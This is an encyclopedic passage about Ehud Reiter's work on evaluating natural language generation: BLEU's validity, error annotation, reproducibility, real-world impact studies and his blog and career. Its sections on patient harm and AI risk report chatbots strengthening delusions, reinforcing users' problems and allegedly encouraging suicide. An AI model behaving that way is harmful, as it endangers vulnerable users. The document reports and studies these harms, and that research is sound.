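| Three-word sequences | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Four-word sequences | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Penalty for shortness | × 0.85 | none |
| BLEU score | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The score is the fourth root of the product of the four proportions. If the output has fewer words (c) than the reference (r), BLEU also multiplies the result by exp(1 − r/c). Here the wrong forecast gets the higher score because it shares the word "late" with the reference and is the same length.

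One sentence is an unfair test, since BLEU's designers meant it for large sets of texts with several references each, and another reference might well say "by midnight". A fairer test is whether average scores agree with people's judgements. Belz and Reiter tested this on weather forecasts in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2006). Belz had built four generators that shared a set of rules, three of which used statistics from the SumTime corpus to choose between wordings. She and Reiter compared all four with SumTime, giving every system the same content to express. Nine people experienced in reading offshore forecasts and 21 others rated the texts from 0 to 5.

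Across the five systems, BLEU's correlation with the experienced readers' ratings was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. However, the readers ranked SumTime first, while BLEU and all the other metrics gave a higher score to the statistical system that always chose the most probable wording. SumTime's developers had avoided some common phrases, which lowered its metric scores even where its wording improved on the forecasters'. For example, "later" occurred 837 times in the corpus and "by midnight" only 184 times, but readers disliked "later" because it meant something else in another type of forecast.

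Reiter and Belz followed this up in their 2009 paper by asking 14 experienced readers to rate clarity and accuracy separately. This time some systems also chose their own content. Across the six systems, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the clarity ratings and −0.27 with the accuracy ratings. None of the five metrics they tested correlated significantly with accuracy. A simple template program came second in the readers' accuracy ratings but last on every metric.

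With so few systems, one unusual result can change a correlation greatly. When Reiter and Belz added reference texts by a third forecaster to their first experiment, BLEU's correlation with the experienced readers fell from 0.79 to 0.70. They concluded that researchers could cautiously use metrics to estimate language quality, but not to judge content.

### The 2018 review

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. He borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute for the outcome they care about, such as the amount of HIV in a patient's blood instead of survival. A substitute is useful only if it reliably predicts the real outcome. Following a German health institute's criteria, Reiter classed correlations of at least 0.85 as high and those from 0.70 to 0.85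 as medium.

BLEU did reasonably well at comparing whole machine translation systems, where most correlations were medium or high. This supported using it for its original purpose of helping developers discard bad ideas quickly. Correlations were poor for individual translated texts, and for both texts and systems in NLG. Reiter concluded that even translation researchers should not use BLEU as their main evidence that a new method works.

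He was also concerned that results varied so much on similar tasks. At an annual translation competition, BLEU's correlation with human rankings of English-to-German systems was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. A researcher who used BLEU on a new set of systems could not know in advance how well its scores would match human rankings.

The review has limits. Reiter searched one archive by title and chose the papers himself. Almost all the human evaluations were ratings or rankings, and none measured a system's effects in real-world use. Those evaluations might also be unreliable, in which case some of the low correlations would be due to the human scores rather than BLEU.

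Reiter now recalls that his research "uniformly" showed BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE, to be very poor predictors of human judgements, but his papers were more favourable. The 2006 paper described automatic metrics as having considerable potential, and the 2018 review endorsed BLEU for developing translation systems. The evidence against using BLEU to check facts is much stronger, and facts matter most in the data-to-text systems he built.

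### Marking the mistakes

By about 2020 Reiter was also unhappy with the usual human evaluation, in which people rate texts on a scale. A developer can't tell what is wrong with a text from a score of 3 out of 5 for accuracy, and two readers may mean different things by that score. Thomson had begun asking readers to mark each mistake instead, and he and Reiter developed this into a protocol called error annotation.

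They tried it on summaries of basketball games, which neural systems wrote from tables of scores and statistics. Consider an invented example: "Chicago narrowly beat Miami 110–98 for its third win in a row, with 24 points from Diaz." The labels below come from a later Aberdeen study of texts about politics by Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2022):

| Marked words | What the data show | Type of error |
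|---|---|---|
| "narrowly" | Chicago won by 22 points | Word |
| "98" | Miami scored 88 | Number |
| "third" | Chicago lost its previous game | Number |
| "Diaz" | Lopez scored the 24 points; Diaz did not play | Name |

The sentence reads well, and a correct version would share most of its words. An annotator finds the errors by checking the sentence against the data, and has to look up earlier games to check "third".

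Thomson and Reiter (2020) proposed this as a gold standard for checking cheaper methods. The following year they invited other researchers to submit techniques for finding the errors, and four teams did. The best submissions had encouraging results, but every automatic one struggled with errors that depended on a calculation or an inference, such as "third" here.

In 2022 Thomson and Reiter compared three rounds of error annotation, each by the same three people on texts from the same three systems. The average number of errors was consistent from round to round, but the counts for individual systems and types of error varied more. This suggests the overall count is more reliable than the breakdown. Because the same people annotated every round, the comparison doesn't show whether others would have found the same errors.

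Annotation is cheaper than a clinical trial but still laborious. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) marked 3,312 factual errors in 180 game summaries written by two LLMs, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, or about 18 errors per summary. They found that putting the game data into JSON, a structured format that labels each value, cut error rates by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen compared with unstructured input.

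A program can also lower its error count by leaving information out. On his blog, Reiter has argued that evaluators should look for missing information, especially in medicine, and that some false statements do far more damage than others. A simple count ignores this difference in severity, giving a misspelt player's name the same weight as a wrong drug dose.

### Can anyone repeat the experiment?

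Reiter's case against BLEU depended on comparing it with human judgement. In *Non-repeatable experiments and non-reproducible results* (2023), Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Simon Mille examined how dependable such judgements are by reviewing five years of human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP), the wider field that includes NLG and machine translation. They estimated that only 5% were repeatable from public information, meaning that the design was described in enough detail and there were no prohibitive barriers to repeating it. With help from the original authors, the figure rose to about 20%. Where researchers had repeated an experiment, the scores and conclusions often differed from the original ones.

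Belz led a larger project, ReproHum, in which laboratories would repeat a selection of published evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), more than 40 researchers in all, reported that just 13% of the papers they considered were suitable. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had chosen, and these were serious enough that they questioned whether the originals were worth repeating. They therefore decided to standardise each experiment first and then run the new version twice.

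Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) found flaws in every experiment selected and described them in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's texts, so participants judged something other than what the paper described. Others had excluded participants or answers without a rule set in advance, or published numbers that did not match their data. Thomson and his colleagues recommended registering the plan beforehand, testing the code, running pilots and correcting errors after publication.

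It is hard to know how typical these experiments were. The sample was small and came from the minority of papers that gave enough information to repeat the work, whose authors may well have been more careful than average. Thomson and his colleagues wrote only that the implications would be worrying if the problems were widespread. Thomson, Reiter, João Sedoc and Belz later surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and another 149 in 2024, and found some improvement in practice and attitudes. However, the surveys relied on researchers' own reports, which can improve more easily than the experiments themselves.

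### Measuring what changes in the world

Even a careful, repeatable experiment may provide little evidence of whether a system is useful. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (2025), Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for studies that measured what changed when people used a system in practice. He estimated that about 0.1% of papers included such a study, and most of those described it only briefly and concentrated on metrics. Companies probably run many such tests without publishing them, so the estimate applies only to published research.

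The other papers could be missing a text's effect on its users, which Reiter helped measure in a trial. Li, Balloccu, Dušek and Reiter (2025) added two LLM features to a rule-based chatbot that gave dietary advice. One rephrased its messages to make them more varied, and the other offered counselling. Both features did well when the team evaluated their texts. The team then ran a seven-week randomised trial with 81 people and found no consistent benefit for diet, emotional well-being or engagement. As with STOP, good texts produced no clear change in behaviour, though the trial was small enough to miss a modest effect.

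Such studies are slow and expensive. If a trial takes 20 months, as STOP's did, the developer might replace the LLM before the results are out. In 2018 Reiter wrote that real-world testing was "clearly not feasible" for academic researchers, and suggested that companies publish their results instead.

He has since become more hopeful, though he still accepts much of the objection. In *NLG Evaluation: Past, Present, Future* (May 2026), Reiter expects most evaluations to remain simpler and cheaper, and asks only that a significant number measure impact. He points out that, besides running randomised trials, researchers can compare outcomes before and after a system is introduced, give different users different versions, or observe how people use it. He agrees that numerical results will soon be out of date and sees this as a reason to add interviews and focus groups, which can show why a system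 helps or fails.

His best example is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) of LLMs that answer health questions. The models did well when researchers gave them a written medical scenario or when another LLM played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described the problem in a confused way. A newer model might do better with real people, but a simulated patient would be a poor way to test that. The example only partly answers the complaint about speed, because it shows what a quick test can miss, but someone still has to repeat the slow test when the model changes.

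### Evaluation in the age of LLMs

LLMs have made some older evaluation methods less useful. Reiter argues that if a program writes better than the person who wrote the reference text, how closely its output resembles that text doesn't measure quality. Most LLM output is fluent, so readability scores no longer separate good systems from bad ones. Ratings by paid online workers have also become less reliable, because some workers use an LLM to do the task.

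Many researchers now ask one LLM to judge another's text, which needs no reference text and can cover qualities such as accuracy. Reiter thinks this works well in some cases and badly in others. He complains, as he did about BLEU, that researchers often don't check whether the method works for their task. As with BLEU, the remedy is to compare the LLM's judgments with careful human evaluation on that task before relying on them.

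Contamination is a newer problem. LLMs are trained on text from the internet, so a model may have memorised a published test along with its answers. Some researchers now keep their test data private, but that makes their work harder for others to repeat, and Reiter and Belz had been trying to make this easier. A model can also score well without having seen the answers. Reiter cites an experiment in which LLMs got very high scores on a benchmark without being given the input data, because the wording of the questions gave clues.

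Average scores also hide rare but serious failures. Reiter's example is a medical system that gives good answers 99.9% of the time and harmful ones 0.1% of the time. If a million people ask it a question, about 1,000 will get a harmful answer. A test on 200 typical questions would most likely find none. He therefore wants evaluators to search for unusual cases and deliberate attacks, and to keep monitoring systems after release.

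The field has accepted some of his earlier criticisms. None of the 25 papers at the main NLG conference in 1990 included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis, but by 2026 reviewers expected one. Both best papers at the 2020 conference were about evaluation. More researchers now ask knowledgeable people to mark specific errors, and reproducibility has become a research subject.

Researchers were slower to accept his case against BLEU. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from 2023 and found that BLEU was still the most popular metric, five years after his review. For 77% of the metrics recorded, the researchers using them gave no reason for their choice. Reiter wrote in 2026 that he now sees BLEU and ROUGE much less often, but he gave no count. His call for impact studies has had the least effect so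 far. He still describes randomised trials as very rare in the NLP literature, and many of the better ones he cites come from medicine.

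## The blog, public views on AI, professional roles and honours

Reiter started his blog in late 2016. In *Reflections on blogging*, Reiter (2025) explains that he was worried by what he calls "LSTM mania". An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text one word at a time, and it was a standard choice for language before the transformer. Top conferences were publishing weak papers that used LSTMs and were hostile to papers that did not, although LSTMs were very bad at the kind of NLG he worked on. Evaluation was also poor, and unusual papers were hard to publish even though he thought they often had the most long-term impact. Before he published his review of BLEU, he put the study design on the blog and asked readers for comments.

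By September 2025 Reiter had written 245 blog posts, about one a fortnight. Each took two to four hours, and he estimates the total at about 20 weeks of work over nine years. A fifth of the non-personal posts had over 1,000 views. The most-read post, a 2017 guide to tools for building NLG systems, was so out of date that he was considering marking it as obsolete.

In 2019 Reiter turned a blog post about explainable AI, which gives people reasons for its output, into a workshop paper. The post took a few hours to write and had 1,078 views. The paper took about two weeks, including the revisions and the talk, and had 53 citations. He decided that turning posts into papers was not worth the time. These numbers don't show which version had more influence, because a viewer may leave after one sentence, while a citation usually means that another researcher found some use for the paper. Better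 evidence of the blog's influence is that researchers he meets used to mention his papers or software and now more often mention the blog. It is harder to tell whether the blog has improved anyone's experiments, and he says only that he likes to think it has helped in a small way.

### Research culture

In *Many Papers on Machine Learning in NLP are Scientifically Dubious*, Reiter (2018) passed on complaints from readers. Some researchers tested on the same data set so often that they could design their systems to suit it. A student with an original project said he had to work much harder than other students to get published. Reiter warned that unhappy people were more likely to have written to him.

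Eight years later, Reiter (2026) was gloomier, arguing in *I am worried by NLP research culture* that the culture of NLP is worse than in 1990, when he finished his PhD. By culture he means the behaviour and values that a community expects, so he is not accusing every researcher. He says that people cared about scientific findings in 1990, but that many now need a certain number of papers at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences to start or finish a PhD or win promotion. He argues that this pressure leads them to cut corners, which they eventually come to see as normal.

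He also thinks it encourages fraud. In 2026 the ACL conference rejected 100 submissions because they cited nonexistent works, which LLMs often invent. Reiter suspects that many papers also contain invented data, but he has no count. He also complains about a lack of openness. He has seen senior reviewers recommend rejecting a paper purely because it did not use neural models, and PhD students have told him that they gave up promising non-neural ideas for this reason. The big conferences also exclude people who cannot travel because of money, visas or caring responsibilities.

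Reiter's comparison with 1990 is hard to check. He agrees that methods have improved since then, but his claim is about motives and rests on his memory of a much smaller field. The evidence of fraud is firmer, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

Reiter now handles these submissions himself, as an editor-in-chief of the ACL's journal, *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL). In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) reports that in some months the editors reject two-thirds of submissions without sending them to reviewers. The most common reason is incorrect formatting. One extreme case was a 40-page Word document that was not about NLP. The editors also reject papers written by LLMs, but only after a person has checked them, because Reiter considers it bad practice to rely on detection software alone. In June he had complained that people who submitted fraudulent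 papers faced no penalty beyond rejection. By the autumn he reported that the ACL's reviewing system might also reject their other submissions.

Editors can also reject a paper for weak content after reading it for 10 to 15 minutes. Reiter admits that this is hardest on unusual papers, as he has seen with his own submissions. He started the blog partly because such papers were difficult to publish, and he now helps to run a system that makes publishing them harder. He defends the practice on the grounds that reviewers cannot cope with the number of poor submissions. A second editor checks each of these decisions, and Reiter tries to be tolerant of interdisciplinary papers that have no obvious alternative journal.

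### Google's wrong nationality

In January 2019, a Google search for Reiter's name showed a box describing him as an "Israeli computer scientist". He was born in Israel to American parents, left at the age of three, and is a dual British and American national. In his blog post *Google: Please Stop Telling Lies About Me*, Reiter (2019) says that he had used Google's feedback option and later verified his identity with the company, but that neither led to a correction. Within a week of the post, Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, had intervened and the box read "American computer scientist".

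Reiter wondered whether a neural network had invented the detail, but he thought it more likely that the software had wrongly inferred it from his place of birth. Readers suggested German Wikipedia, which described him as Israeli-American, as another possible source, but Google's German box already listed his nationality correctly. Nobody outside Google established the cause.

He had never been very involved in debates about AI ethics, but the experience made them real to him. He argued that companies that use algorithms to generate content have a moral responsibility, and probably a legal one, for its accuracy. When a newspaper gets a fact wrong, people can complain to someone there, whereas Google's formal channels had not worked for him. The quick correction does little to weaken his point, because it came after a well-known academic complained in public, which most people in his position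 could not do to the same effect.

### What LLMs could not do in 2023

In *What LLMs cannot do*, Reiter (2023) collected research on the limits of the models of that time. Young children were much better than language models at working out which objects make a machine light up and play music, and the models sometimes succeeded only because a published psychology paper contained the solution. GPT-4 was much more likely to count the letters in a row of i's correctly when there were 30 than when there were 29, because "30" is the more common number on the internet. Reiter also included a question from GAIA, a set of questions that are fairly easy for people but were hard for LLMs. It asked in which city a museum keeps certain Vietnamese moth specimens, and a few minutes of searching would turn up a catalogue with the answer in its title.

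These examples are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. A model that can write and run a short program can count 29 letters as easily as 30, and one that can search the web can find the catalogue. Reiter also tentatively suggested that LLMs struggle with many types of reasoning but are superb at finding published answers. That no longer explains what they can do, since they have solved mathematical problems that had no published solution.

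His more general advice to readers, not to assume that a model's abilities go together as a person's do, has lasted better. Someone who can count to 30 can count to 29, but the GPT-4 result showed that this inference fails for a machine that works differently. Developers still have to test a model on the particular task.

He also concluded that people and LLMs working together should be able to do things that neither could do alone. In August 2025 he shared a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of many experiments, which found that such combinations did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone. They did better at creating content, such as reports, than at making decisions. Reiter (2025) posted on Bluesky that this difference did not surprise him.

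### Harm to patients

People increasingly ask chatbots about their own health, and in the spring of 2026 Reiter asked his contacts for evidence of harm to these users. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* (Reiter, 2026) excludes studies in which volunteers pretend to be patients, because real patients care more about the answers and may behave differently.

Websites such as the AI Incident Database collect individual reports, which show what can go wrong but not how often, because most people have never heard of these sites. Clinical trials provide stronger evidence, but Reiter found only one with real patients. In that trial, 100 people used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while a doctor watched, ready to stop the conversation. The doctors did not stop any conversations, but in three cases they gave extra safety information or corrected minor errors.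 A trial of 100 people is too small to rule out rare but serious harms.

The largest study used psychiatric records covering 1.5 million people in Denmark, from September 2022 to June 2025. Olsen and colleagues found 38 cases in which a chatbot had done harm, for example by strengthening a patient's delusions. This was less than 0.1% of the patients who used the psychiatric service. The percentage doesn't measure the risk to chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, and a case could be counted only if someone mentioned the chatbot to a clinician who recorded it.

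Reiter concluded that chatbots are usually safe but harm a few people, especially those with mental health problems. He wants governments to make companies report such incidents, as many already do for medicines and medical devices. He does not want patients to give up chatbots. He argues that a person who switches from TikTok to a chatbot is probably safer, because developers can work to reduce a chatbot's errors, while anyone can post almost anything on TikTok.

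### Views on AI risk

Reiter had little patience with the debate about AI that followed the release of ChatGPT. In *Evaluating chatGPT*, written in April 2023, Reiter (2023) says that testing the system was far more constructive than debating whether it threatened humanity. His "cynical view" was that much of the debate, though not all, came from people who needed the attention of politicians and journalists and could not comment on the technology. This was unfair to some of those involved, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, who was also calling for caution by then. Criticising people's motives also does not settle whether the danger is real.

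Reiter was concerned about a harm closer to his own work. Years before LLMs, he and his colleagues had worried that an upsetting text could trigger a reader's heart attack. *I want a benchmark for emotional upset* (Reiter, 2025) describes a study by Reiter's student Simone Balloccu, who collected 2,400 statements from people about why they found it hard to eat healthily. Balloccu had ChatGPT reply to each statement, and nutrition experts judged 15% of the replies unsafe. One person had gained weight because of medication for depression, and ChatGPT suggested keeping a food and exercise journal. The expert called this dangerous because the person could not control the weight gain.

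Reiter wanted to build a standard test for such replies and said he would postpone his retirement to do it, but he could not get funding. Members of AI companies' safety teams politely told him it was not their priority. One said that governments largely set those priorities, and that the British and American governments were concentrating on criminals and terrorists. Reiter pointed to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had just become the AI Security Institute and which he described as explicitly focused on supporting the police and security services.

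In November 2025, after the BBC interviewed mothers who said chatbots had encouraged their sons to kill themselves, Reiter wrote that AI safety researchers in general, and the Institute in particular, "seem to have little interest in this".

The Institute (AISI) has done more on the subject than he suggested. It gave Trinity College Dublin a major research grant to study AI companions, including the emotional dependence they can create. It lists "Human Influence" among its areas of work, and in June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It also helped to lead a study of vulnerable users, published in *Nature Medicine*. According to the University of Oxford, the researchers simulated people with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis and ran 810 conversations with nine leading models. Worrying behaviour by the models was widespread,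 though much less so in newer ones, and it often built up gradually as supportive replies reinforced the user's problem. Replacing a single bad reply early on made the rest of the conversation safer.

The Institute has funded and helped to lead this research, so "little interest" is too strong, though Reiter may be right that it gives more weight to security. He could also fairly object that simulated users are even further from real patients than volunteers are, and the researchers warn that their results do not show how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

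Other evidence supports his concern about the chatbots themselves. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests that Mpathic, a Seattle company, ran using 300 role-played conversations designed by 50 clinicians. In the tests, six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had trouble when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

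In his May 2026 paper on evaluation, Reiter wrote that safety evaluation is "probably more important to society than performance evaluation", because performance mainly interests companies and academics, while safety matters to everyone who uses the technology. This distinction is too sharp, since patients also care whether a health chatbot gives good advice, and a missed diagnosis is a failure of both performance and safety. By then his idea of safety had broadened to include hackers and terrorists as well as suicide and bad medical advice, and he cited an international report on AI safety led by Bengio. He did not discuss whether AI could threaten humanity as a whole, a question he had dismissed in 2023.

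### The second book

Reiter reused a lot of material from his blog in his second book, *Natural Language Generation*. Springer published it in 2024, although the University of Aberdeen gives the year as 2025 in its retirement notice. The book focuses on questions that stay the same whether a developer uses rules, an LLM or a future technology, so it should become outdated more slowly than his textbook with Dale.

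### Offices, awards and students

Reiter has chaired SIGGEN, the ACL's special interest group for NLG. He also co-chaired the 2017 International Natural Language Generation conference (INLG) in Santiago de Compostela. In 2022 INLG gave its first Test of Time award, for older papers that have had a major impact, to his 2007 paper on data-to-text architecture. Reiter said the paper had around 300 citations and that, although he was proudest of his journal papers, it was one of his favourite conference papers.

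His former student Margaret Mitchell won the ACL's own Test of Time award in the same year, for work on image description that she did during her PhD at Aberdeen. She later co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of language models that Reiter recommended in his post on their limits. Another student, Francesco Moramarco, won a best-paper award for human-centred NLP at a major conference, also in 2022. In September 2025 Reiter reported that apps his students had built to encourage safer driving had produced statistically significant reductions in unsafe incidents in Britain and Nigeria.

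Mitchell, now at the AI company Hugging Face, co-organised a meeting in Aberdeen on 1 and 2 June 2026 to mark Reiter's retirement. RetroEval's *Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026) describes it as a chance to look back at how evaluation had changed and to explore remaining problems. In his closing talk, Reiter criticised the field's research culture.

*Ehud Reiter and the University of Santiago de Compostela*, a retirement tribute by Ramos-Soto, Nikolay Babakov and four colleagues from Santiago, describes his influence on them. They recall that they came from fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics that deals with vague categories, and were almost unknown in NLG when they met him at a workshop in 2015. He was interested in their work, and research visits to Aberdeen followed. They say that his emphasis on evaluation with people changed how they did research and shaped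 their weather-forecasting system, GaliWeather. He also co-supervised Babakov's PhD.

### Retirement

Reiter retired in the summer of 2026 and became an emeritus professor. He can no longer be the main supervisor of new PhD students, but the University of Aberdeen's *Professor Ehud Reiter* page lists four students he still helps supervise. He continues to edit TACL and write the blog.

In *Retirement Plans*, Reiter (2026) says he wants to keep working on AI that helps patients directly, perhaps as a personal assistant that helps them manage an illness and make informed decisions. He also intends to keep pressing for more rigorous experiments, though he expects this to be hard because the lack of rigour is part of the research culture. He hopes to spend a month or two at a time in other laboratories, which he could not do before, and to give more advice to students and early-career researchers.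 He would also like to try writing popular science or science fiction.
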